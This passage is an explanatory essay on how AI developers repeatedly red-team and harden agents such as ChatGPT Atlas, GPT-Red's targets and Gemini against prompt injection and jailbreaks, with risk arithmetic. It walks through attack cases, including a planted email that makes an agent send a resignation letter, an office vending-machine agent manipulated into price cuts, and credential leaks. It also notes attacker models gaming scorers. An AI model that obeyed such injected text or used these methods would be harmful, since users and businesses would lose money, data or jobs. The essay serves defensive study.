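# Continuous adversarial hardening of AI products after release, and whether it lowers real-world risk

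## What continuous hardening is and what is claimed for it

In continuous adversarial hardening, a developer repeatedly attacks its own AI product after release, fixes the weaknesses it finds, and sends the fixed version to users. This matters most for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or an email account, because anyone who takes control of an agent can use everything its owner has given it access to.

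ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser that OpenAI launched in October 2025, had an agent of this kind. In "agent mode" it read web pages, clicked and typed in the user's own browser. OpenAI's post *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) demonstrates an attack on the agent. The attacker plants an email in the user's inbox containing text that directs the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. Later the user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. While doing this, the agent comes across the email, treats the planted text as a genuine instruction and sends the resignation instead of writing the reply.

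OpenAI found this attack itself, using an automated attacker, a language model built to find attacks on the agent. It then used the attack to strengthen Atlas. After the update, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*, agent mode detected the planted email and flagged it to the user. OpenAI has since scheduled Atlas to stop working on August 9, 2026. It announced in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* that the browsing agent's abilities would move into ChatGPT and into Codex, the company's coding product.

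### Who attacks, and who is harmed

The resignation email is an example of prompt injection, in which text makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. Language models are vulnerable to this because they receive their instructions and the material they are to work on through the same channel. The US standards institute NIST (2025) likens this to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database treats data entered by a visitor as a command and runs it.

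Prompt injection is indirect if the injected text is in content that the model reads, such as an email or a web page. For example, a fraudster might hide text in a web page that tells a browsing agent to send him money. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, mentions a drained bank account as one possible result. The attacker is an outsider, and the victim is the agent's user.

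In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the text into the conversation himself. For example, a customer might talk a shop's AI support agent into a refund he isn't owed, and the shop would bear the loss. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses the example of refunds to argue that any support agent, human or machine, needs hard limits on what it can give away, because some customers will mislead it. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a similar experiment on an AI agent that ran a working vending machine in the company's office. An automated attacker got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer that at $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order.

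Sources define prompt injection and its types differently, which matters when reading the figures that developers publish. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* limits the term to attacks by a third party who is neither the user nor the AI, which covers only indirect injection. The GPT‑Red announcement gives results for "direct" injections, but it lists files, web page banners, email bodies and tool outputs as the places where an attacker might insert text. Its "direct" may therefore differ from NIST's, which requires the attacker to be the main user of the system.

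A jailbreak is an input that a user writes to get a model to give help its developer has forbidden. A universal jailbreak works across a range of forbidden requests. Suppose a scammer asks for an email that impersonates a bank, the model refuses, and he rephrases the request until it complies. He has defeated the developer's restrictions, but the email's recipients are the ones who lose money. NIST classifies jailbreaks, along with direct prompt injection, as attacks by a system's main user.

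Misuse is when someone uses an AI product to harm others, with or without a jailbreak. SC Magazine's summary of an earlier edition of the NIST guide gave phishing emails (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money) as an example of such abuse. A fraudster posing as a landlord can also ask a model to correct the grammar of a letter requesting a deposit. Nothing in that request looks forbidden, and the model only corrects the grammar as asked, but a tenant who pays still loses the deposit. NIST's category of "misuse enablement" is narrower and covers only attackers who get round a technical restriction.

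These distinctions matter because an agent has to follow its user's instructions over anyone else's to resist indirect prompt injection, but has to refuse its user to resist jailbreaks and misuse. An agent that no planted email could mislead would still polish the false landlord's letter, so progress on prompt injection does not help prevent fraud that users themselves commit.

### The cycle and its vocabulary

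Red teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. Human security teams normally do this work, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026), though developers increasingly use automated attackers. Adversarial training means training a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them.

A safeguard is any protection outside the model's own training, such as a classifier that screens text, a step where the user must confirm a payment, a limit on permissions, or a ban on an account. Some safeguards remove abilities. For example, ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode switches off live browsing, agent mode and deep research so that an injected instruction has fewer capabilities to exploit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*).

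The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of test scenarios, in which the attacker reaches their goal. The two rates can differ widely. If an attacker tries twenty emails in each of ten scenarios, and one email works in each, the rate is 5% by attempts and 100% by scenarios. OpenAI used both in its GPT‑Red announcement. The rate also depends on what the user asks. In 2025, outside researchers reported an email attack on ChatGPT to OpenAI, which said the attack worked half the time in testing when the user's request was worded in one particular way.

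The hardening cycle begins with red teaming, mostly automated, which finds a class of attacks that work. The developer trains an updated model against them, tightens the safeguards around it, and ships both to users. It then watches for real-world attacks, uses what it learns to inform further red teaming, and repeats the cycle. OpenAI calls this its "rapid response loop". The idea predates the December post. Fortune (2025) reported that when Atlas launched, OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, was already promising systems to detect and block attack campaigns quickly.

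### OpenAI's two claims

In its December post, OpenAI claims that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". (Social engineering is the manipulation of people into giving up information or access.) According to Fox News, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has likewise warned that such attacks may never be fully mitigated. OpenAI also claims that a proactive and fast response loop "can continue to materially reduce real-world risk over time".

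The claims are compatible, because a bank can halve its fraud losses even though banks have not eliminated fraud. But the comparison with scams may not hold, and The Decoder called it misleading.

In the second claim, OpenAI says that it is "optimistic", which is weaker than reporting a result, while "continue to" implies that the risk has already begun to fall. Elsewhere in the post, OpenAI expects the reduction to come from the cycle combined with research on new techniques and more investment in other security controls. The claim concerns real-world risk, but the post includes no measurement of it. Tech Digest reported that a spokesperson declined to say whether the new measures had measurably reduced successful injections. OpenAI has since published falling attack success rates for later models, but those come from its own tests.

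Some security researchers doubt the approach. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security told Nolan that red teaming catches obvious failures but does not change "the underlying dynamic". He thinks the remedy is to set clearer limits on what these systems may do and whose instructions they should follow.

### Five premises

OpenAI does not set out its argument in steps, but as reconstructed here, it needs roughly five premises: developers find attacks before criminals do; fixes carry over to new attacks; attacks therefore take more resources; this deters or limits attackers; and exposure does not grow faster than resistance. These premises are tested in the rest of the text.

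OpenAI argues that it can find attacks before criminals do because it has full access to its models, including reasoning that it hides from outsiders, knows its own defences, and has a great deal of computing power. It also reports that its automated attacker found strategies that appeared in neither its human red teaming nor outside reports. That is some evidence of a head start, but criminals do not report their methods, so they may already have known these strategies. Nolan also writes that, soon after the launch of Atlas, several outside security researchers showed that a few words hidden in a Google Doc or a clipboard link could manipulate the agent. A head start is less important than it seems, however, because a developer that learns of an attack from its first victims can still protect other users.

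Whether a fix also works against new attacks matters much more. The resignation email no longer worked after the update, but OpenAI had used that attack to harden the agent, so the result shows only that the agent now resists that attack. The better test is a held-out attack, which the developer keeps out of training and uses only for testing. If training teaches the model to recognise little beyond the attacks it has seen, an attacker needs only a new variant, and the developer has to keep fixing variants one at a time.

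Attack cost is the money, time and skill that an attacker spends per attempt or per success. If the cost per attempt stays the same and the success rate falls from one in ten to one in a hundred, each success costs ten times as much. OpenAI expects the cycle to "continuously raise the cost of exploitation". However, the cost per attempt changes over time. OpenAI notes that its automated attacker improves as the underlying models improve, and criminals can use better models too.

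OpenAI's argument has an unstated step, which is that a higher cost changes what attackers do. A rise from one dollar to ten will hardly deter a thief who expects a thousand from each victim, though it may deter one who takes small sums from many people. Even a thief who carries on will rob fewer people if his time and money are limited. Others may switch to a product with weaker defences, which is known as displacement. The risk to the hardened product then falls, but the total harm may not.

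The last premise concerns exposure, which is how often a product meets content or users that could attack it and what it could do if an attack worked. OpenAI concedes that agent mode "expands the security threat surface". The agent may meet hostile text in emails, attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums and any web page, and it can send money or delete files. The trend is towards more exposure. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* that OpenAI is folding the browsing agent into a ChatGPT desktop "super app", and OpenAI promises in its own notice that the new app will have multiple tabs, downloads and support for account logins. If the success rate per attempt halves while agents meet three times as many attacks, the number of successful attacks rises by half, and the harm rises further if each agent can also reach more of its user's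 accounts.

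## What residual risk means and how it is calculated

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international bodies for people who write safety standards, defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. The probability depends on exposure to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm. In the resignation email case, letting an agent read the inbox creates the exposure. The hazardous event is the agent obeying the planted text, and a user who notices in time may still stop the letter.

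NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) takes its definitions of inherent and residual risk from COSO, an American body that issues guidance on corporate risk. Inherent risk is the risk an organisation faces if its management does nothing directly to alter it. Actual residual risk is what remains after management has acted. Target residual risk is the amount the organisation would prefer to carry, and the actual amount should not exceed it.

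The ISO/IEC guide defines tolerable risk as the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society, and safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. A product can therefore be safe in this sense even if some attacks on it succeed, and the guide states that every product has some residual risk. It also calls for a review of the tolerable level when new technology or knowledge makes further improvement affordable. An attack success rate that users accept this year may be unacceptable next year if a competitor has shown how to halve it cheaply.

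Inherent risk is hard to establish for an AI agent. Developers don't release agents without any defences, so nobody observes how much harm an undefended agent would do. But developers can compare one release with the next, and a claim to reduce risk "over time" most naturally means that residual risk falls between releases.

Residual risk also depends on whose losses are counted. COSO's definitions concern the risk to an organisation, so an organisation that follows them will record its own losses. A shop would record the refund that a customer talked its support agent into. An AI developer might record lawsuits and lost subscribers, but it has no reason to record the deposit that a tenant paid to a fake landlord whose letter its model had corrected. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of its guidance on AI, also counts harm to individuals, communities and society, and notes that residual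 risk directly affects the people who use a system. Measuring whether hardening lowers real-world risk requires counting losses to anyone, including people who have never used the product.

### The basic formula

*Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025) measures a risk by multiplying its likelihood by its impact. In one example, a health information system has about 12,000 records. Its managers believe there is a 70% chance that a criminal group will attack it and a 30% chance that the attack would succeed, which makes a 21% chance of a loss. The loss would be about $1.3 million if the attackers destroyed the data and $2.5 million if they disclosed it. Multiplying these losses by 21% puts the risk between $273,000 and $525,000, not counting any lawsuits or lost customers.

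That calculation suits an organisation worried about one large attack. A popular AI product may face millions of small ones, so the number of attempts takes the place of the chance of an attack:

expected loss = attempts × success rate per attempt × average loss per success

"Expected" here means the statistical average over many repetitions. The loss in any one year may be far above or below that average.

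One has to do this calculation separately for each kind of attack and add up the results, because the kinds differ in all three factors. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded much more often when the model was using a browser than when it was writing code. A single average over both would depend on the share of attacks aimed at each. Suppose 0.1% of attacks succeed against a coding agent and 5% against a browsing agent. If attackers divide their attempts equally, the average is about 2.6%. If they shift to nine browser attacks in every ten, it rises to about 4.5%, although neither agent has become weaker. A developer could also lower its published average by adding attacks that are easy to block to the test.

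Of the three factors, a developer can estimate only the success rate in its own laboratory. The number of attempts and the loss per success depend on criminals and victims, so estimating them requires reports from users, banks and the police, or monitoring of the product in use. NIST warns in its AI guidance that risk measured in a controlled setting may differ from risk in operation, so even the laboratory success rate may not hold in real use. The falling attack success rates that OpenAI has published therefore measure only one factor, and only for the attacks in its tests.

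### Three measures that can disagree

The following invented figures describe one product in two separate years. Between those years, the developer hardens the product, and it becomes much more popular with both users and attackers.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted attacks | 1 million | 10 million |
| Success rate per attempt | 3% | 0.5% |
| Successful attacks | 30,000 | 50,000 |
| Loss per success | $50 | $50 |
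| Total loss | $1.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Tasks that users give the agent | 100 million | 2 billion |
| Loss per task | 1.5 cents | about 0.13 cents |

The success rate per attempt measures how well the product resists an attack that reaches it. It has fallen sixfold, so by this measure the engineers' hardening has worked. The total loss measures how much harm attacks on the product do, which is what the police or a regulator would want to know. It has risen by two thirds. The loss per task is what a user risks, on average, by handing over one more task, and it has fallen twelvefold.

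Hardening accounts for only part of that twelvefold fall. Better resistance reduced the loss per task by a factor of six. The remaining factor of two arises because attempts grew more slowly than tasks, going from one per hundred tasks to one per two hundred. A lower loss per task also does not mean that each user loses less. If the same million people used the product in both years but gave it twenty times as many tasks in the second, the average loss per person rose from $1.50 to $2.50.

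None of these measures isolates the effect of hardening, which requires comparing the second year with a hypothetical second year in which the developer left the product alone. Ten million attempts at the old success rate of 3% would have caused $15 million in losses, so on these figures hardening prevented $12.5 million of losses. This assumes that attackers would have made the same number of attempts either way. They might well have made more against a weaker product, in which case hardening prevented more.

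A developer in this position could truthfully say that it had reduced risk even if its customers had lost more money than the year before, as a critic might point out. It is unclear from OpenAI's phrase "materially reduce real-world risk over time" which comparison it means. The calculation also leaves out the defences' side effects, such as false alarms that interrupt legitimate work.

### Repeated attempts

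A low success rate per attempt protects a target much less if the attacker can keep trying. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and suppose that each attempt is independent of the others, which means that the outcome of one does not affect the chances of the next. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

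1 − (1 − p)^k

When p is 0.05%, or one in two thousand, a single attempt will almost certainly fail. A thousand attempts give about a 39% chance of at least one success, and roughly 1,400 give an even chance. Software can easily make that many attempts unless something limits them.

Real attempts are seldom independent, so the formula can be too pessimistic. If 99 of 100 test scenarios are immune to an attack and the last gives way 5% of the time, the average success rate is again 0.05%. But after a thousand attempts on each scenario, the attacker will almost certainly have broken the weak one and none of the others, which is 1% of scenarios instead of the 39% the formula gives. When scenarios differ in this way, a formula that uses only the average rate will overstate how many are broken.

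In tests of Anthropic's models, repeated attempts raised the success rate of attacks, but by less than they would if attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed. *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* (The Decoder) reports that strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Independence would predict about 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes Anthropic's documentation, which gives rates for the later Opus 5 of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within fifteen, where independence would predict about 3%.

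Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, developed a formula for jailbreaks that allows for differences between requests. They gave each forbidden request its own chance of success per attempt and modeled those chances with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1. For large N, the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts is roughly proportional to N^−α, where α depends on how many requests are very hard to break. If α is 0.4, making ten times as many attempts leaves about 40% of the previously unbroken requests still unbroken. The share would fall much faster if every request had the same chance of success.

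Feng and colleagues used a hundred attempts per request to predict the success rate after a thousand, with an average error of under 2 percentage points, against about 12 for a simpler method. They also found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, was less successful than another on the first attempt but more successful by the fifteenth. Comparing attacks on single attempts may therefore misidentify the more dangerous one. The fitted values also may not apply to other requests or attacks.

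Independence can also fail in the attacker's favour. An attacker who learns from each refusal will do better on his hundredth attempt than on his first, so the formula understates his chances if p comes from first attempts. He can also choose his target. In the example of the hundred scenarios, an attacker who knew which one was weak would need only about twenty attempts on average. Once he has found an attack that works, he can send it to thousands of people whose agents share the same weakness, so successes come in clusters. But the developer can end the series of attempts early by banning the attacker's account or quickly fixing the weakness.

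A published attack success rate may be hard to convert into the chance that a determined attacker gets in. Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each browser environment but reported successes as a percentage of all attempts. With improved safeguards, the rate for Opus 4.5 was 1.4%. That rate would mean the attacker got into about 1.4% of environments if all the successes came from a few environments where every attempt succeeded, or about 76% if every attempt was independent and equally likely to succeed.

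### When an attack pays

So far the number of attempts has been a given, but attackers decide how many to make. For someone who attacks for money, an attempt is worth making if

success rate × gain per success > cost per attempt

Suppose a successful attack brings in $50 and each attempt costs $1. At a success rate of 3%, an attempt brings in $1.50 on average, for a profit of 50 cents. At 0.5%, it brings in only 25 cents, for a loss of 75 cents. Hardening that lowers the rate from 3% to 0.5% would therefore make a rational attacker give up, as well as cutting the success rate sixfold. But if automation lowers the cost of an attempt to 10 cents, the attack is profitable again at 0.5%, and the developer would have to push the success rate below 0.2% to deter the attacker.

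Improvements therefore affect some attackers much more than others. A fall in the success rate from 3% to 0.5% deters attackers who pay between 25 cents and $1.50 per attempt. Attackers with lower costs still profit, but less. In the hypothetical product above, attempts rose tenfold while the success rate fell, which makes economic sense only if most attackers were paying less than 25 cents per attempt or gaining more than $50 from a success.

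This calculation uses the attacker's gain, which may be very different from the victim's loss. An attacker who plants the resignation email gains little or nothing, but the user could lose a job. Someone acting from spite, or a spy who wants a particular document, may continue long after a thief would have stopped. A thief may also abandon a profitable attack if another product offers a better return.

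Many attacks also have an upfront cost, the work of discovering a method. Suppose this work costs $5,000, each attempt costs 10 cents, and 0.5% of attempts bring in $50. Attempts then earn an average profit of 15 cents each, so the attacker needs more than 33,000 of them to recover the $5,000. If the developer notices the attack and blocks it after 10,000 attempts, the attacker has recovered only $1,500. A fast response can thus make an attack unprofitable even if the success rate before the fix was no lower than usual. The argument is weaker if attackers share or sell their methods, since discovery then costs each of them much less.

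### What a clean test result shows

When no attack succeeds in a developer's test of a product, the measured success rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. Putting zero into the formula would give an expected loss of zero, regardless of the number of attempts.

Surgeons have the same difficulty with an operation that has not yet gone wrong. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that they use the rule of three. If an event has not happened in n independent cases, and n is more than about 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. The rule follows from the formula for repeated attempts. If the true rate is p, the chance that the event never happens in n cases is (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5% when p is close to 3/n. If the rate were higher, the chance of seeing the event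 at least once would be more than 95%.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* recently reported that no attack on Opus 5's browser agent succeeded in any of 129 test scenarios. By the rule, this result is compatible with a weakness in up to 3/129 of scenarios, which is about 2.3%, or one in 43. Showing that the rate is below 0.05% would take about 6,000 independent tests without a successful attack. Repeating similar attacks within the same 129 scenarios is a poor substitute because those attempts would tend to fail together.

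The bound also holds only for attacks like the ones in the test. It requires the test cases to be a random sample of those the product will meet, but attackers deliberately look for whatever the developer has missed. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, for which the rule gives an upper bound of 1.5%. When the model was operating a graphical interface without additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The 1.5% bound was valid for the coding environment but could not be applied to the graphical interface.

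A further condition is that the testers would have noticed a successful attack. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to medical evidence, advises readers of a study that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. For example, a grader that checks only whether an AI agent completed a payment might miss that the agent revealed the user's address.

Treating 3/n as an estimate of the actual rate would be the opposite mistake. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several such bounds compounds their pessimism. If two products both pass every test, but one developer ran 129 tests and the other 1,290, the first product's bound is ten times as high only because its developer ran fewer tests. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* likewise warns that cautious upper bounds can backfire when used in later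 calculations about decisions. It recommends starting from what is already known about the likely rate and carrying the full range of uncertainty through the calculation. For a new agent, the record of earlier models on similar attacks would be an obvious starting point.

### Rare, very large losses

Every successful attack on the invented product caused a $50 loss, which is unrealistic. Most thefts from users of a browsing agent might be small, but if a user manages a company's payments, one attack could steal millions of dollars.

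Suppose that, on average, one of the 50,000 successful attacks expected in the second year costs its victim $10 million, and the rest still cost $50 each. The expected total loss rises from $2.5 million to about $12.5 million, four fifths of it from that one attack, and the average loss per successful attack rises from $50 to about $250.

The developer could easily miss this. If such attacks strike independently at an average of one a year, about 37% of years will have none. Someone who collected data in one of those years would find an average loss of $50 and conclude that the product was one-fifth as risky as it is. When a year with one large theft is followed by a year with none, losses fall by 80%, even if the developer has changed nothing. Year-to-year totals are therefore weak evidence of whether hardening reduces risk when a few large cases make up most of the loss.

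Quinn and colleagues point out that a moderate loss every week may add up to more than a major loss that seldom happens. They note that an organisation's leaders may prefer to see either the loss per occurrence or the yearly total, but only the yearly total accounts for frequency. A weekly loss of $50,000 comes to $2.6 million a year, while a $10 million loss once in ten years averages $1 million a year.

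In the example with the $10 million theft, however, the rare case accounts for most of the expected loss. Hardening that stopped every $50 attack but missed the large one would cut the measured success rate almost to zero, yet reduce the expected loss by only a fifth. Limiting the agent's payouts to $10,000 would leave the success rate unchanged but reduce the expected loss from about $12.5 million to about $2.5 million.

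An average also doesn't show how losses are distributed among people. A bank might absorb 50,000 losses of $50 as a cost of business, but a single loss of the same total, $2.5 million, could ruin a customer. Organisations can account for this by limiting the size and reach of a single incident. Quinn and colleagues give the example of a retailer that tolerates website outages of up to four hours affecting no more than 5% of its customers. For a browsing agent, the equivalent would be a limit on any one user's loss, alongside a target for the average.

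## Finding attacks automatically and training the model against them

A developer needs more working attacks than people can write to train a model in a way that lowers the success rate per attempt. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's researchers found their first successful injections against Gemini models by hand, but could not keep up as new versions arrived. OpenAI had the same problem, and both companies built automated attackers.

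### The Atlas attacker

The automated attacker that found the resignation email was a language model that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning. In this method, a program scores a model's actions, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. The attacker wrote injections, and its score depended on whether the Atlas agent followed them.

Before committing to an attack, the attacker could send a draft to a simulator, which ran the agent on the planted text and returned a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker used this record to revise the draft and try again. The record showed whether the agent had overlooked the text, recognised it as hostile, or begun to obey and then stopped, whereas a result of "failed" alone would not distinguish these cases. OpenAI does not show the agent's reasoning to outsiders.

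Reinforcement learning suits this work because an attack on an agent may take many steps and show its result only at the end. To send the resignation letter, the agent has to open the planted email, treat it as an instruction, write the letter and send it. Nobody can mark each word of the email as right or wrong, but reinforcement learning needs only a check of whether the letter went out, which a program can easily do. OpenAI reports that its attacker could steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. Most earlier automated red teaming had only made a model print a particular phrase or take one wrong action.

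Late signals are still a problem when every attack in a batch fails, because they all get the same score and the attacker can't learn from them. The simulator helps here too, by letting the attacker revise its drafts so that it succeeds more often.

OpenAI then trained new versions of the agent against its best attacker, focusing on attacks that the current agent failed to resist. Its December post doesn't give the attacker's success rate, so it is hard to judge how strong the attacker was. OpenAI has published far more about GPT-Red, the attacker it announced in July 2026.

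### How GPT-Red learns

OpenAI started from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained GPT-Red with roughly as much computing power as it spends on the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. The method is self-play, in which an attacker and its opponents, the defenders, learn at the same time by competing. One round goes as follows:

1. The training system picks a task, such as summarising the week's emails, and a defender to carry it out.
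2. It picks a place for the attack, such as the body of one email, and a goal, such as making the defender send a secret key to an outside address.
3. GPT-Red sees limited information, typically the user's latest message and the original email. It tests drafts on the defender, up to a limit, and submits one.
4. Automatic checks reject the attack if it breaks the rules, and GPT-Red then scores zero.
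5. The system puts a valid attack into the email, and the defender carries on with its task from that point.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender carried out the attacker's goal. The defender earns one for ignoring the attack and finishing the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The rules in step 4 keep the attacks realistic. GPT-Red may alter one tool result or a few ordinary files, but not the user's standing instructions or the way a search tool works. Without these limits, it could succeed by changing things that no real attacker could reach.

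An attacker can also exploit the scoring. In one of OpenAI's examples, the defender was instructed never to output Unicode symbols, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the scoring program would count as a violation. OpenAI says its attackers commonly exploit ambiguous cases like this. These cases reveal a badly written test more than a danger to users, so some of the "successes" in training are of little use.

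The trial runs in step 3 make a large difference. In a preliminary experiment with an untrained attacker, OpenAI compared independent attempts with the same number of attempts that each drew on the results of the previous one. The attempts that built on earlier results succeeded on more test cases, and the difference grew with the number of attempts.

### Why the defender must finish the task, and why there are several

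If OpenAI rewarded the defender only for resisting attacks, the defender could score well by ignoring every email and web page, or by refusing to work. OpenAI points out that a model that does less is harder to attack, but does not count this as useful robustness. Rewarding only the finished task would also fail, because a model can finish the task and still do what the attacker wants. In one published simulation, GPT-5.3-codex correctly answered a question about Apple's accounts but also sent the user's login credentials to the attacker, which the user could not have noticed from the answer alone.

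In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow type of attack that worked and stopped looking for others. A product trained on those attacks would have had little exposure to any other type. OpenAI therefore used many defenders, including some that were very resistant to different types of attack, so that GPT-Red had to look for each one's particular weakness. To check that this worked, OpenAI trained an early version against nine fixed defenders, then tried the attacks that had beaten each one on the other eight. These attacks often failed, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them to each defender.

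The defenders have to keep learning too. When OpenAI trained only the attacker, it became good at beating the defender it trained against but worse against models it had not trained against. In self-play, where both learn, the attacker's success rate dropped whenever the defender learned to resist its current approach and recovered when it found another. Defenders trained through self-play also improved faster than defenders trained against attackers that did not learn, and they ended up more resistant to direct injections kept out of their training. That comparison used a smaller GPT-5 model and a narrower set of tasks than the full run.

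After GPT-Red finished training, OpenAI used it to write attacks for training GPT-5.6, the model customers would use. Because GPT-Red was no longer learning, GPT-5.6 could become very resistant to its attacks and still have weaknesses that an attacker trained against GPT-5.6 would find. OpenAI therefore plans to keep training stronger attackers. It had already used weaker predecessors of GPT-Red on earlier models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to its paper and GPT-5.3 according to its announcement.

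OpenAI also trained GPT-Red on jailbreaks, though less than on prompt injection. To stop it from scoring with trivial attacks, OpenAI rejected any jailbreak that already contained the forbidden material and only asked for a superficial change, such as a translation, because the answer would tell the user little new. This rule is sensible for requests about chemical weapons, but it leaves a gap for fraud, where a scammer posing as a landlord may already have a letter and only need the model to polish it.

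### How strong the attacker is

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on scenarios from a public competition in which people had written injections against AI agents. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red found a successful attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human red teamers.

GPT-5.1 was an old model by then, and OpenAI had not trained it against strong automated attackers. When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 under the same conditions, less than 4% of its attempts succeeded. That figure is a share of attempts and the 84% is a share of scenarios, so the two are not directly comparable, but GPT-Red's success depends heavily on which model it attacks.

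Testing draft attacks also explains some of GPT-Red's lead over humans. OpenAI gave the same scenarios to GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker. When GPT-5.5 had to write a single attack without testing it, it did about as well as the humans. It did much better when it could test drafts on the defender, and GPT-Red did better still.

SiliconANGLE reported that Dylan Hunn, one of GPT-Red's creators, told MIT Technology Review that compared with a human it is "very, very good at finding exactly what will work". The test measured this skill in particular, because the competition had already fixed the setting and the goal, and GPT-Red had to find text that achieved it. In a footnote, OpenAI cautions that GPT-Red is not better than human red teamers in general, since people may think of scenarios or whole classes of attack that it misses.

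OpenAI also tested GPT-Red against a version of its coding agent, Codex, that ran on the small model GPT-5.4 mini. The attacker had ten tasks, each of which was to make the agent leak data, and it could choose their order and apply what it learned on one to the next. GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red solved harder ones. Training the attacker therefore seems to help most where simple attacks fail, which is where a hardened product would need testing.

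The office vending machine was a more realistic target, because GPT-Red had only partial information about the model and software that ran it. OpenAI supplied a description of the system and a close simulation of it. After testing many messages on the simulation, GPT-Red sent its attack to the live agent, posing as a trusted administrator, and met all three goals: the price cut, the cheap new item and the cancelled order. This shows that an attack developed in a simulation can work against a real business. But it is a single case, and few criminals would have such an accurate copy to practise on. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and tests of new safeguards were under way when it published the result.

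### Google DeepMind's method for Gemini

Google DeepMind had described its own cycle a year earlier, in May 2025. Its *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) calls the process "model hardening" and says the aim is to make attacks harder, costlier and more complex, since no model is completely immune.

Shi and colleagues used four procedures to generate attacks instead of training one attacker through self-play. Three repeatedly revise a candidate attack and keep the versions that bring Gemini closer to obeying. Two of these rely on the probabilities Gemini assigns to its possible responses, while the other needs only the text Gemini produces. The fourth rewrites successful attacks for other situations, which yields many thousands of varied examples.

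The attacker in these tests might want a user's passport number, but does not know the number or what the user has discussed with Gemini. The researchers therefore looked for attacks that would work on many users. They wrote thousands of artificial conversations, then used some to search for attacks and others to measure how well those attacks worked.

To train Gemini 2.5, Shi and colleagues generated varied conversations involving many tools and kinds of private data, then inserted successful attacks into them. They got examples of the right response to each attack by giving the model an extra warning about private data and keeping only the answers in which it ignored the attack and did what the user had asked. Training on these answers in effect taught the model to respond this way without the warning. The researchers then trained the model further with reinforcement learning, which did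 not require example answers.

Like OpenAI, Google DeepMind trained its model both to resist the attack and to finish the user's task. The attack success rate fell by about 47% on average across the main tests, though the result depends heavily on the type of attack. Unlike GPT-Red, the attackers used against Gemini did not learn from a population of improving opponents, but the researchers could rerun them on each new version.

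### Hardening without retraining

Retraining a large model is slow and expensive. In *RvB*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a cycle that instead updates only the model's guardrail, a filter that blocks harmful requests. One AI system wrote jailbreaks, and another studied those that succeeded and added rules to the guardrail. The two systems alternated for four rounds, and neither was trained further.

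The guardrail blocked none of the attacks at first and 45% by the final round. The average number of turns needed for a successful jailbreak rose from 1.5 to 11.09. Turn counts measure an attacker's effort directly, which success rates alone do not. If every turn takes the same effort, each successful jailbreak became about seven times as much work. But most attacks still succeeded, and eleven turns take an automated attacker very little effort.

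The later guardrails also did better against jailbreaks from earlier rounds, and they blocked few harmless requests. On JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests, the share blocked rose only from 96% to 99%. The original guardrail looked strong on this public test even though it stopped none of the first jailbreaks the attacking system devised against it.

In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues had one AI agent attack ten weaknesses in a pharmacy's software while another repaired the code. After five rounds, the repairs succeeded 90% of the time. In a comparison system whose agents cooperated, the repair blocked the attack only by breaking the software in up to 60% of cases. The competing agents caused no such damage. The researchers think this is because the attacker's detailed reports showed the repairer exactly what to fix.

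Both experiments were small. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that having the attacker and defender take turns is a simplification, since real attackers do not wait for the defender to finish a repair. Their results show that a cycle can help within a few rounds, but not how long the improvement would continue.

### Does the developer have the advantage?

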